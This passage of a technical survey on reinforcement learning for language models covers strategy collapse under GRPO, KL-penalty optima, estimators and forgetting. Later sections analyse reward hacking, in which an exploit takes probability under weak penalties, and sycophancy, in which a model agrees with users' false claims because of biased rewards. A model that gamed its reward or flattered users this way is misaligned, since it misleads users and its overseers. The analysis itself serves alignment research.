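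An entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ erases A's lead over B if training runs to convergence, because the optimal probabilities are proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ and A and B earn the same reward. With $\alpha=0.1$, C keeps only about 0.002% at the optimum, and as $\alpha$ shrinks the optimum approaches 50% A and 50% B. Training must converge for each value of $\alpha$ to reach these optima, and a small bonus acts slowly. *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that when such a bonus is added to the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded answers decays exponentially at rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the ratio of A to B takes about 69 units of time to fall from 3 to 1.7, while C falls to 1% in little more than three.

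The distinction between the two gradients also explains a disagreement about GRPO. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) apply the ordinary gradient to the scores and calculate that each GRPO update widens the expected log ratio between two correct answers by an amount proportional to the difference in their probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead model training with the replicator equation and conclude that GRPO preserves the ratio on average. GRPO implementations usually compute the ordinary gradient, which favors Lochab and colleagues' calculation. Neither model is exact, because a network's answers share weights and Adam rescales the gradient of each weight.

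### What finite samples do to rare correct answers

Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. If the three-answer policy is sampled in groups of eight, about 17% of the groups contain no B. Suppose one such group contains six copies of A and two of C. The mean reward is 0.75, so each A has an advantage of 0.25 and each C has an advantage of −0.75. A step of size 1 along the averaged gradient raises A's score by 0.1875, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. After normalization, A's probability has risen from 60% to 66.4% and B's has fallen from 20% to 18.4%, although B is also correct.

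This happens more often as an answer becomes rarer. When B has a probability of 1%, it appears in fewer than 8% of groups of eight, and when its probability is 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1% of them. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible once an answer's probability is far below one over the group size. Mathematically, it isn't strictly irreversible, because B still gains probability whenever it appears, but a run that visits each prompt only a few times may never sample it again.

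Sampling can also shift a model toward one strategy when the exact gradient would not. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy policy with three correct outputs that began equally likely. Exact gradients would have kept them equally likely, but GRPO concentrated on whichever one appeared most often in the early samples. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a similar random drift for GRPO, even though their average update preserves the ratios between the strategies' probabilities. However, their equation for the noise doesn't include the advantages. In GRPO, the advantages are all zero when every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, so the drift stops on that prompt.

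The natural policy gradient has its own sampling problem, because to treat rare and common answers equally it must divide each sampled answer's update by that answer's probability. If an answer appears once in a hundred samples, its update is multiplied by a hundred. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out of the ordinary softmax update but not out of the replicator version, which therefore has higher variance.

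### Learning only from successes or only from failures

A baseline changes the update from each sample but leaves the expected update the same. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares pairs of baselines, one lower and one higher, that give the gradient estimate exactly the same variance, and finds that they still lead to different learning paths. A low baseline makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried, which the paper calls committal behavior, while a high baseline makes it less likely to repeat its recent choices.

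Training only on correct answers is an extreme case of a low baseline, since it amounts to rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training only on wrong answers amounts to rewards of 0 and −1. The rewards in the two schemes differ by a constant, so the expected gradients are identical, as the three-answer example confirms. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a step of size 1, sampling A changes the scores of A, B and C by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, and sampling B changes them by −0.6, 0.8 and −0.2. Weighting these changes by the probabilities of A and B, 0.6 and 0.2, gives expected changes of 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16. With rewards of 0 and −1, only sampling C changes the scores, by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8, and weighting these changes by C's probability of 0.2 gives the same expected changes.

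Individual updates are very different, however. Reinforcing a sampled A lowers the probability of B, while penalizing a sampled C raises the probability of both correct answers. Once C has disappeared, the penalties stop because there are no failures left to penalize. Reinforcement continues, and each sample of A or B takes probability from the other, so the policy can drift by chance toward one of them long after it has stopped making mistakes.

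In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 training problems. One run updated the model only on correct answers, another only on wrong ones, and the PPO and GRPO runs used both. They measured pass@k, the percentage of test problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

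| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only on wrong answers improved single-answer accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO and GRPO did, and the resulting model did no worse than the starting model at 256 attempts. Training only on correct answers left the model well below the starting model at 256 attempts. Output entropy also dropped quickly in that run, but stayed close to the starting model's when training used only wrong answers. Since the exact objectives have the same gradient, these differences must come from how each run samples answers and applies its updates. The MATH results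 are stronger evidence than those on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where a difference of ten percentage points is three problems.

A compromise that trained on both failures and successes, but gave successes a tenth of their usual weight, reached 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256. The pattern depends on the starting model. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO and training on failures both improved accuracy at every number of attempts, while training on successes brought no improvement. GRPO's pass@64 on MATH was slightly higher than that of training on failures, at 98.2% against 98.0%.

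### Strategy collapse in language models

A fall in pass@k does not by itself show that one correct strategy has displaced another. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, and in the three-answer example that total rises under every rule. But concentrating on one strategy can raise accuracy on the first attempt and lower it over many attempts when the strategies do not work equally well on other prompts. Suppose A and B are general methods that both work on the training problems, but only A works on 90% of test problems and only B works on the other 10%. A model that uses A 75% of the time and B 25% solves 70% of the test problems on one attempt and 99.9% within 16 attempts. If it uses A 91.2% of the time and B otherwise, it solves 83% on one attempt but only 97.7% within 16.

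More direct evidence comes from formal theorem proving, where the proof assistant Lean checks every step. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a 2024 DeepSeek prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs of each. The trained model did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts and worse with several hundred. They ranked the correct proofs of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the starting model. Training usually raised the probability of the highest-ranked proofs and almost never that of the lowest-ranked ones.

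He et al. countered this bias by reducing the reward for correct proofs to which the policy already assigned a high probability. The most probable proof in a group received about three quarters of the full reward, and the least probable received all of it. During one pass through the training set, the starting model solved 7,707 theorems, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the adjusted reward solved 8,023. The adjusted-reward run also used a stronger KL penalty, but a control run with only the stronger penalty did little better than the starting model when given many attempts. GRPO with the ordinary reward, the stronger penalty and two updates per batch solved 8,008, which suggests that part of the bias comes from how the algorithm applies its updates.

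Lochab and colleagues instead added a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 competition problems, without a KL penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks was 68.4% with GRPO and 73.2% with the added penalty, while pass@1 was about 34% with both. They also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that were absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem, which was 18.2% with GRPO and 21.5% with the added penalty. This second measurement bears directly on whether different correct solutions survive, although solutions with different expressions may still use the same method.

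Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, make the strongest claim, that the loss of strategies eventually destroys accuracy. They group answers into strategies by how training on one answer affects the others. For each pair of sampled answers, they compute the inner product of the gradients of their log probabilities, which approximates how much reinforcing one answer raises the log probability of the other. Two answers belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and have similar effects on the other answers. On correct solutions to MATH benchmark problems, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

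Huang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about step size and answer length, GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one strategy. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy often rose and then dropped abruptly late in training. Concentration never lowers accuracy in the three-answer example, so this drop needs a further explanation. To explain it, they prove a second theorem, that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to remain accurate across problems with varied answers. GPQA, a science test with four answer choices, does not meet the theorem's condition, so they treat it as an exception where concentration need not cause a collapse.

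Their remedy is to prompt the model with four different solution methods for each training problem and penalize methods that gain probability faster than the rest. On the 2026 AIME competition, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% after GRPO and 56.7% after this training. Adding only the method prompts to GRPO left the score at 43.3%, so the gain depended on the penalty. The scores average four attempts at each of 30 problems, so the difference is 16 correct answers out of 120.

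Sometimes a model concentrates on one strategy simply because that strategy works better. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with PPO on number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics, and sorted their solutions into reasoning patterns. They measured how well each pattern worked by giving the models the beginning of a solution that followed it and letting them finish. Training shifted the models toward the patterns with the highest success rates, while the success rate within a pattern often changed little. The more successful patterns earned more reward on average, so any of the update rules above would eventually favor the best one.

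Even when the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the best strategy, it can take a long time. In a three-action example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy that started with 5% probability on the best action and 1% on a worse one came close to the optimum within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved toward the worse action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. If training had ended before then, it would have looked as if the worse action earned more reward.

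### Whether it matters which correct answer survives

If a user asks once and needs one correct answer, a policy that always writes A is as good as one that alternates between A and B. It may be better, because its behavior is more predictable and the strategy that becomes more common during training is often the more reliable one, as Chen and colleagues found. The reward favors higher single-attempt accuracy, as He and colleagues accept. On this view, the loss of B is a harmless side effect.

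The argument holds as long as the model faces prompts like those in training and makes one attempt at each. It fails for proof search and for programming with automatic tests, where a system can generate hundreds of candidates and keep any that passes, so even a method that rarely succeeds is useful. It can also fail during training, when only B works on a harder prompt. A policy that has nearly stopped using B then produces groups of answers that are all wrong, and under GRPO it learns nothing from them.

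Equally rewarded policies can perform differently if conditions change after training. Lochab and colleagues prove that when any limited number of correct answers might stop working, the policy that spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers keeps the most probability on working ones in the worst case. In the three-answer example with C gone, if the more common of the other two answers stops working, the even policy is correct half the time, the natural gradient's policy a quarter of the time, and the ordinary gradient's policy never.

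Barzdukas and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can sharply change a model's behavior on prompts outside the training set. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters with equal probability. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions with the label A and refused those with the label B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

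The two characters in that experiment earned different rewards because Bob refused the training questions. If Bob had also answered them correctly, both would have earned the same reward, and the ordinary gradient would have made the more common character even more common. The model's behavior on label B would then have depended on a small difference in how often it used each character before reinforcement learning began.

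## KL penalties and the solutions they favour

A KL penalty toward the starting model makes that model's output probabilities part of the training objective. For each prompt, exactly one distribution over answers then maximizes the objective, and that distribution depends on the starting model no matter how long training runs. Without the penalty, the starting model's probabilities affect only where training begins.

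### The optimum of reward minus penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The products in the denominator do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, $Z$, gives a probability distribution:

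$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, the unique optimum is $\pi^*$. To get $\pi^*$, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and renormalize.

Suppose the reference model is the three-answer policy from before, which writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. A and B earn 1, and C earns 0. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.6e$, $0.2e$ and 0.2, which normalize to 68.7% for A, 22.9% for B and 8.4% for C. With $\beta=0.1$, the reference probabilities of A and B are instead multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the normalized probabilities are 75.0% for A, 25.0% for B and 0.001% for C.

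A is three times as likely as B in both cases. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this from the ratio of two optimal probabilities, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the last term disappears, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model at every $\beta$. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common correct one.

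As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches 75% A and 25% B, which is also where the natural policy gradient ends without a penalty. But when $\beta$ is exactly zero, every mixture of A and B is equally good, and the ordinary gradient drifts toward A alone. The ordinary gradient therefore ends at different points with a tiny penalty and with none, although a tiny penalty acts so slowly that a run of normal length may not show the difference.

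When rewards differ, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts relative to the starting model's probabilities. If B earned 1.1 instead of 1, the two answers would be equally likely at $\beta=0.1/\ln 3$, or about 0.091. A larger $\beta$ would favor A, the more familiar answer, and a smaller one would favor B. At $\beta=0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the 0.1 difference in reward multiplies the odds of B over A by more than $10^{43}$.

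*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak because a positive probability can still be tiny, such as 0.001%.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution the samples come from. The penalty above averages over answers generated by the policy, which is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over answers generated by the reference model. Reverse KL is large when the policy often generates answers that are very rare under the reference model, while forward KL is large when the policy has nearly stopped generating answers that are common under the reference model.

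The textbook illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. This example is behind the slogan that reverse KL causes collapse. The slogan seems to apply directly to reinforcement learning, because maximizing the penalized reward means minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$.

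*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target distribution is sound, since in the limit of small $\beta$ it only filters out wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. The paper attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL, which does little to stop a policy with limited flexibility from ignoring parts of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) agrees about reverse KL but argues that without an entropy bonus the target itself shrinks to the single highest-reward answer. That holds only if one answer has the highest reward, because when several correct answers tie, the target in the paper's derivation becomes uniform over all of them.

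GX-Chen and colleagues reject the slogan. The bell curve misses a peak because it can have only one, whereas a policy flexible enough to match the target has zero divergence from it in both directions. They also show that reversing the direction of the penalty changes the target. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example, C keeps 10.6% at $\beta=1$ and 1.8% at $\beta=0.1$, and A is still three times as likely as B. The forward penalty therefore preserves more of the wrong answer without improving B's position relative to A.

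Part of this dispute is about what counts as diversity, and no experiment can settle which goal is better. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, so they consider a target that keeps two correct answers at 99 to 1 already collapsed. Kruszewski and colleagues consider keeping that ratio ideal.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favored. Their theory does not fully explain this result, because the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s and these runs did not. Any run that settled on 2 reversed the starting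 model's preference. The ordinary gradient and chance in sampling are more likely causes, because both can enlarge one number's lead before a weak penalty corrects it.

Their remedy adds a term to a good answer's reward: $\beta$ times the log of how many times more probable the most familiar good answer is than that answer under the reference model. In the three-answer example, B's reward rises from 1 to $1+\beta\ln 3$, which makes A and B equally likely at the optimum. In many of the runs with this change, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On a creative question-answering task, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 after RLOO with the ordinary reward and 4.14 with the adjusted reward and a reverse-KL penalty.

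*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective and treats the KL penalty only as counteracting it. This explanation best fits runs without the penalty. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes, reinforcement learning is equivalent to reverse-KL minimization only when the penalty is on, so the many runs with verifiable rewards that omit it have no reverse-KL target to collapse toward.

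### Matching a target distribution directly

Kruszewski and colleagues propose choosing the target first and then training the policy to match it. Their target, $p$, is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, which in the three-answer example is 75% A and 25% B. To measure the mismatch they use α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at $\alpha=0$ to reverse KL at $\alpha=1$. Apart from a cap on large values, each sampled answer receives the score

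$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1$$

Suppose the policy has drifted to 90% A, 5% B and 5% C. With $\alpha=0$, the scores are −0.17 for A, 4 for B and −1 for C, so training strongly favors B, the correct answer that the policy rarely gives. With $\alpha=0.999$, A and B both score almost exactly 0 and C still scores −1, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement of correct answers.

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover was trained on about 10,000 Lean theorems. Before and after training, it generated 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out theorems. The table counts a theorem as easy if at least 80% of these proofs were correct. The version of GRPO used here does not divide by the standard deviation.

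| Training | Became easy | Solved before, unsolved after | Unsolved before, solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| Distribution matching, $\alpha=0.999$ | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| Distribution matching, $\alpha=0.25$ | 26 | 3 | 7 |

Changing $\alpha$ made a large difference while the target stayed fixed, which supports the view that the choice of divergence matters in practice. But a strong KL penalty in GRPO protected almost as many theorems as distribution matching with $\alpha=0.25$. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergences have different optima given the network's limits or only lead training along different paths. Their evidence comes from one task and one starting model.

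Li and colleagues add a matching term to GRPO. Within each group of sampled answers, it penalizes the squared difference between the policy's length-adjusted relative probabilities and a target that depends on reward. On a set of hard optimization puzzles such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with the added term. They present the method as an approximation to forward KL, but they replaced forward KL with squared error for stability, so the result does not show how much of the gain comes from the KL direction.

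### Estimators and where they enter the update

A program cannot sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. Let $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled answer. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the policy has moved to 80%, 10% and 10%. The true reverse KL divergence is 0.0915. $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average exactly 0.0915, while $k_2$ averages 0.0811. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative for a single sample, and it usually varies less between samples.

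An accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. Changing the weights changes the average estimate in two ways, by shifting the probability of each answer and by shifting the estimate for each answer. If a designer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the shift in probabilities. If the designer adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the program differentiates the estimate but treats the sampled answers as fixed, so the gradient includes only the shift in the estimates.

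The table shows how each choice changes A's score in a toy softmax policy, with $\beta=1$ and a step of size 1 along the exact expected gradient. The policy writes A more often than the reference model does, so a working penalty should lower this score.

| Estimator and place | Change in A's score |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.157 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the reward | +0.032 |
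| $k_2$ in the loss | −0.157 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | +0.043 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.200 |

The true reverse-KL gradient gives −0.157, and putting $k_1$ in the reward reproduces it. Putting $k_1$ in the loss has no effect on average, because its gradient is the gradient of the log probability, which averages to zero. Putting $k_2$ in the loss also gives the exact gradient for whole answers, although $k_2$ misestimates the divergence. With $k_3$ in the loss, the update follows the gradient of forward KL. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model in this example, because it takes the most reward from B and C, the answers the policy already writes too rarely.

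In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with either $k_1$ or $k_3$ placed in either the reward or the loss. Putting $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried. With $k_1$ in the loss, several runs became unstable, probably because the term adds noise but does not, on average, pull the model toward the reference model. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

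InstructGPT's penalty corresponds to $k_1$ in the reward and GRPO's is $k_3$ in the loss, so they penalize different things although both are called KL penalties. Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward gave better final accuracy. At $\beta=0.05$, the relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and under 4% on the sciences, so the experiments do not show that an exact gradient mainly helps a model generalize to new subjects.

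All these gradients assume the current policy wrote the answers. When an older policy wrote them, none of the four tested versions gives the exact gradient of the whole-answer penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights each version needs in that case.

### How GRPO aggregates preferences

Because $k_3$ in the loss behaves like forward KL, GRPO does not lead to the exponential formula. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive its stationary policies, meaning those that an update based on the policy's own answers would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping, which has no effect at such a point. Their condition for any answer with positive probability is

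$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-\left(\mathcal{A}(y)-\bar{\mathcal{A}}\right)/\beta}$$

where $\mathcal{A}(y)$ is the answer's expected advantage in a group sampled from the policy and $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$ is the average over answers. They call the penalty reverse KL, but they use the name for the direction that most of the other work here calls forward.

A and B have equal rewards, so their advantages are equal and they again keep their 3-to-1 ratio. The methods differ in how much probability they leave on C. The GRPO column uses the formula for very large groups.

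| $\beta$ | C with a reverse-KL penalty | C with a forward-KL penalty | C with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.04% |

GRPO leaves less of C than a plain forward-KL penalty does because it also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. As the policy becomes more consistent, the standard deviation shrinks, which has the same effect as reducing $\beta$.

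Vojnovic and Yun call this a change in how training aggregates preferences, because the final policy combines the reference model's preferences with those in the reward. The exponential formula takes a weighted geometric average of the two, so the size of a reward difference matters. With groups of two, GRPO uses only which answer scored higher. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and noisy judgments favor one of them 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.04$, GRPO's stationary policy produces the favored answer 91% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model would convert the same 60% preference into a reward difference of 0.405, and the exponential formula would then produce the favored answer more than 99.99% of the time.

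GRPO's solution can also depend less on the reference model. For a question with one correct and one wrong answer, GRPO's stationary policy in the large-group limit gives the correct answer a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small its positive starting probability. At $\beta=0.04$, this bound is 99.8%, whereas the exponential formula would give only 7% if the starting probability were one in a trillion. The difference is theoretical for such rare answers, because training would almost certainly never sample them. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty's gradient and removing the division by the standard deviation restores an optimum like the exponential one.

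### Whether the penalty prevents reward hacking

Designers often justify the KL penalty as a defense against reward hacking. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential formula implies that the optimal policy can make an answer at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and no honest answer succeeds. The exploit can reach only about 2% with $\beta=0.1$, but it takes nearly all of the probability with $\beta=0.04$. If honest answers earn the same reward as the exploit, it stays as rare relative to them as it was at the start. The penalty therefore protects least on prompts where the starting model almost never succeeds honestly.

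A learned reward model's errors have no fixed upper limit. An answer with starting probability $p$ overtakes typical answers when its excess reward is greater than about $\beta\ln(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-billion answer and $\beta=0.1$, an excess of 2.1 is enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) develops this kind of argument for heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. It proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in usefulness. Such a policy nearly always writes ordinary answers, but very occasionally writes an extremely overrated one. The open reward models it tested appeared to have lighter tails, so this failure is possible but not established.

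In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against one reward model and graded them with a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. As the policies moved further from the initial policy, the gold score first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so it acted much like stopping training early.

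More recent comparisons with verifiable rewards show that KL penalties can both help and hurt. In Shah and colleagues' stable runs, weaker penalties gave higher accuracy. But when they deliberately trained on answers from policies several updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, and either of the two stable penalties prevented this. In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem proving, the penalty preserved rare proofs, but fewer theorems became easy for the model to prove. These experiments did not measure reward hacking, and a proof checker leaves little to exploit, so they give no reason to expect that a penalty would correct a faulty reward.

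### Direction and size of drift in sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, shows what a penalty can and cannot do about a biased reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exponential formula and derive the exact change in how often a policy agrees with a false claim. If $g$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, the change at the optimum is

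$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\;e^{R/\beta}\right)$$

where the covariance is over answers from the reference model. When the penalty is strong, this is approximately $q(1-q)\Delta/\beta$. Here $q$ is how often the reference model agrees, and $\Delta$ is the average reward of its agreeing answers minus that of its correcting answers. The reward decides the sign of $\Delta$ and so the direction of the drift, while $\beta$ affects only the size.

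Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more reward than every correcting one. The optimal policy then agrees 34% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 76% at $\beta=0.1$. If correcting answers earn 0.2 more instead, it agrees 26% and 5% of the time, respectively. A stronger penalty therefore reduces both the harmful change and the helpful one. If the reference model never agrees with the claim, the optimal policy never does either, whichever answer the reward favours.

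This separation can fail when the penalty is weak, because $e^{R/\beta}$ then weights the highest rewards very heavily. Suppose correcting answers always earn 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 2. Correcting answers earn more on average, and agreement falls at $\beta=1$. Below about $\beta=0.35$, the rare high-scoring answers dominate and agreement rises. The choice of $\beta$ therefore affects the direction of the change as well as its size, and a developer who tested only a strong penalty would not expect agreement to rise under a weak one.

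Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a test set where the user suggests something false. Public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. However, they varied N and did no training, so the results do not show how $\beta$ affects a trained policy.

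Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to human comparisons in which labelers preferred agreement to correction. Their proposed fix subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example with a constant gap, the right deduction is 0.2. They prove that, of the policies that meet this requirement, the fix yields the one closest to the original optimum, but they have not tested it in training. The fix also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit that detector's errors.

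### Staying near the start without a penalty

A policy can also stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept far more of their performance on unrelated tests.

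They attribute this to on-policy sampling. To separate its effect from that of learning from wrong answers, they compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers both stayed close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, both moved further. On-policy sampling therefore explained the result better than learning from wrong answers did.

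The paper's theorem goes further and states that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In the three-answer example, that policy is 75% A and 25% B, with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. The ordinary softmax gradient instead approaches 100% A, with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. The proof describes training as repeatedly filtering out wrong answers and fitting the policy to what remains. This preserves the ratio between correct answers, as the natural gradient does. The ordinary gradient changes that ratio in this example, so the proof does not describe it.

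Despite the counterexample, on-policy training does tend to stay near the starting model, though it need not find the nearest solution. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a correct answer that the starting model would write once in a million attempts, which is a divergence of 13.8 from that model. On-policy training would rarely sample such an answer and would usually reinforce a more likely one first.

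Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that how far a model moves from its starting point predicts how much it forgets. In a small network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, a curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about images of clothing. For language models, it explained 71%. When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to minimize KL, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on answers from another model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. These results suggest that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting mainly through the answers it selects for training, since another algorithm can get the same benefit from the same answers.

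*Retaining by Doing* (2025) only partly confirms this account. GRPO again produced smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all the models, methods and data sets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation, and models that had moved further did not always forget more.

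## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. GRPO therefore optimizes a different objective with the division than without it, even when the rewards are identical.

### One and four correct answers out of eight

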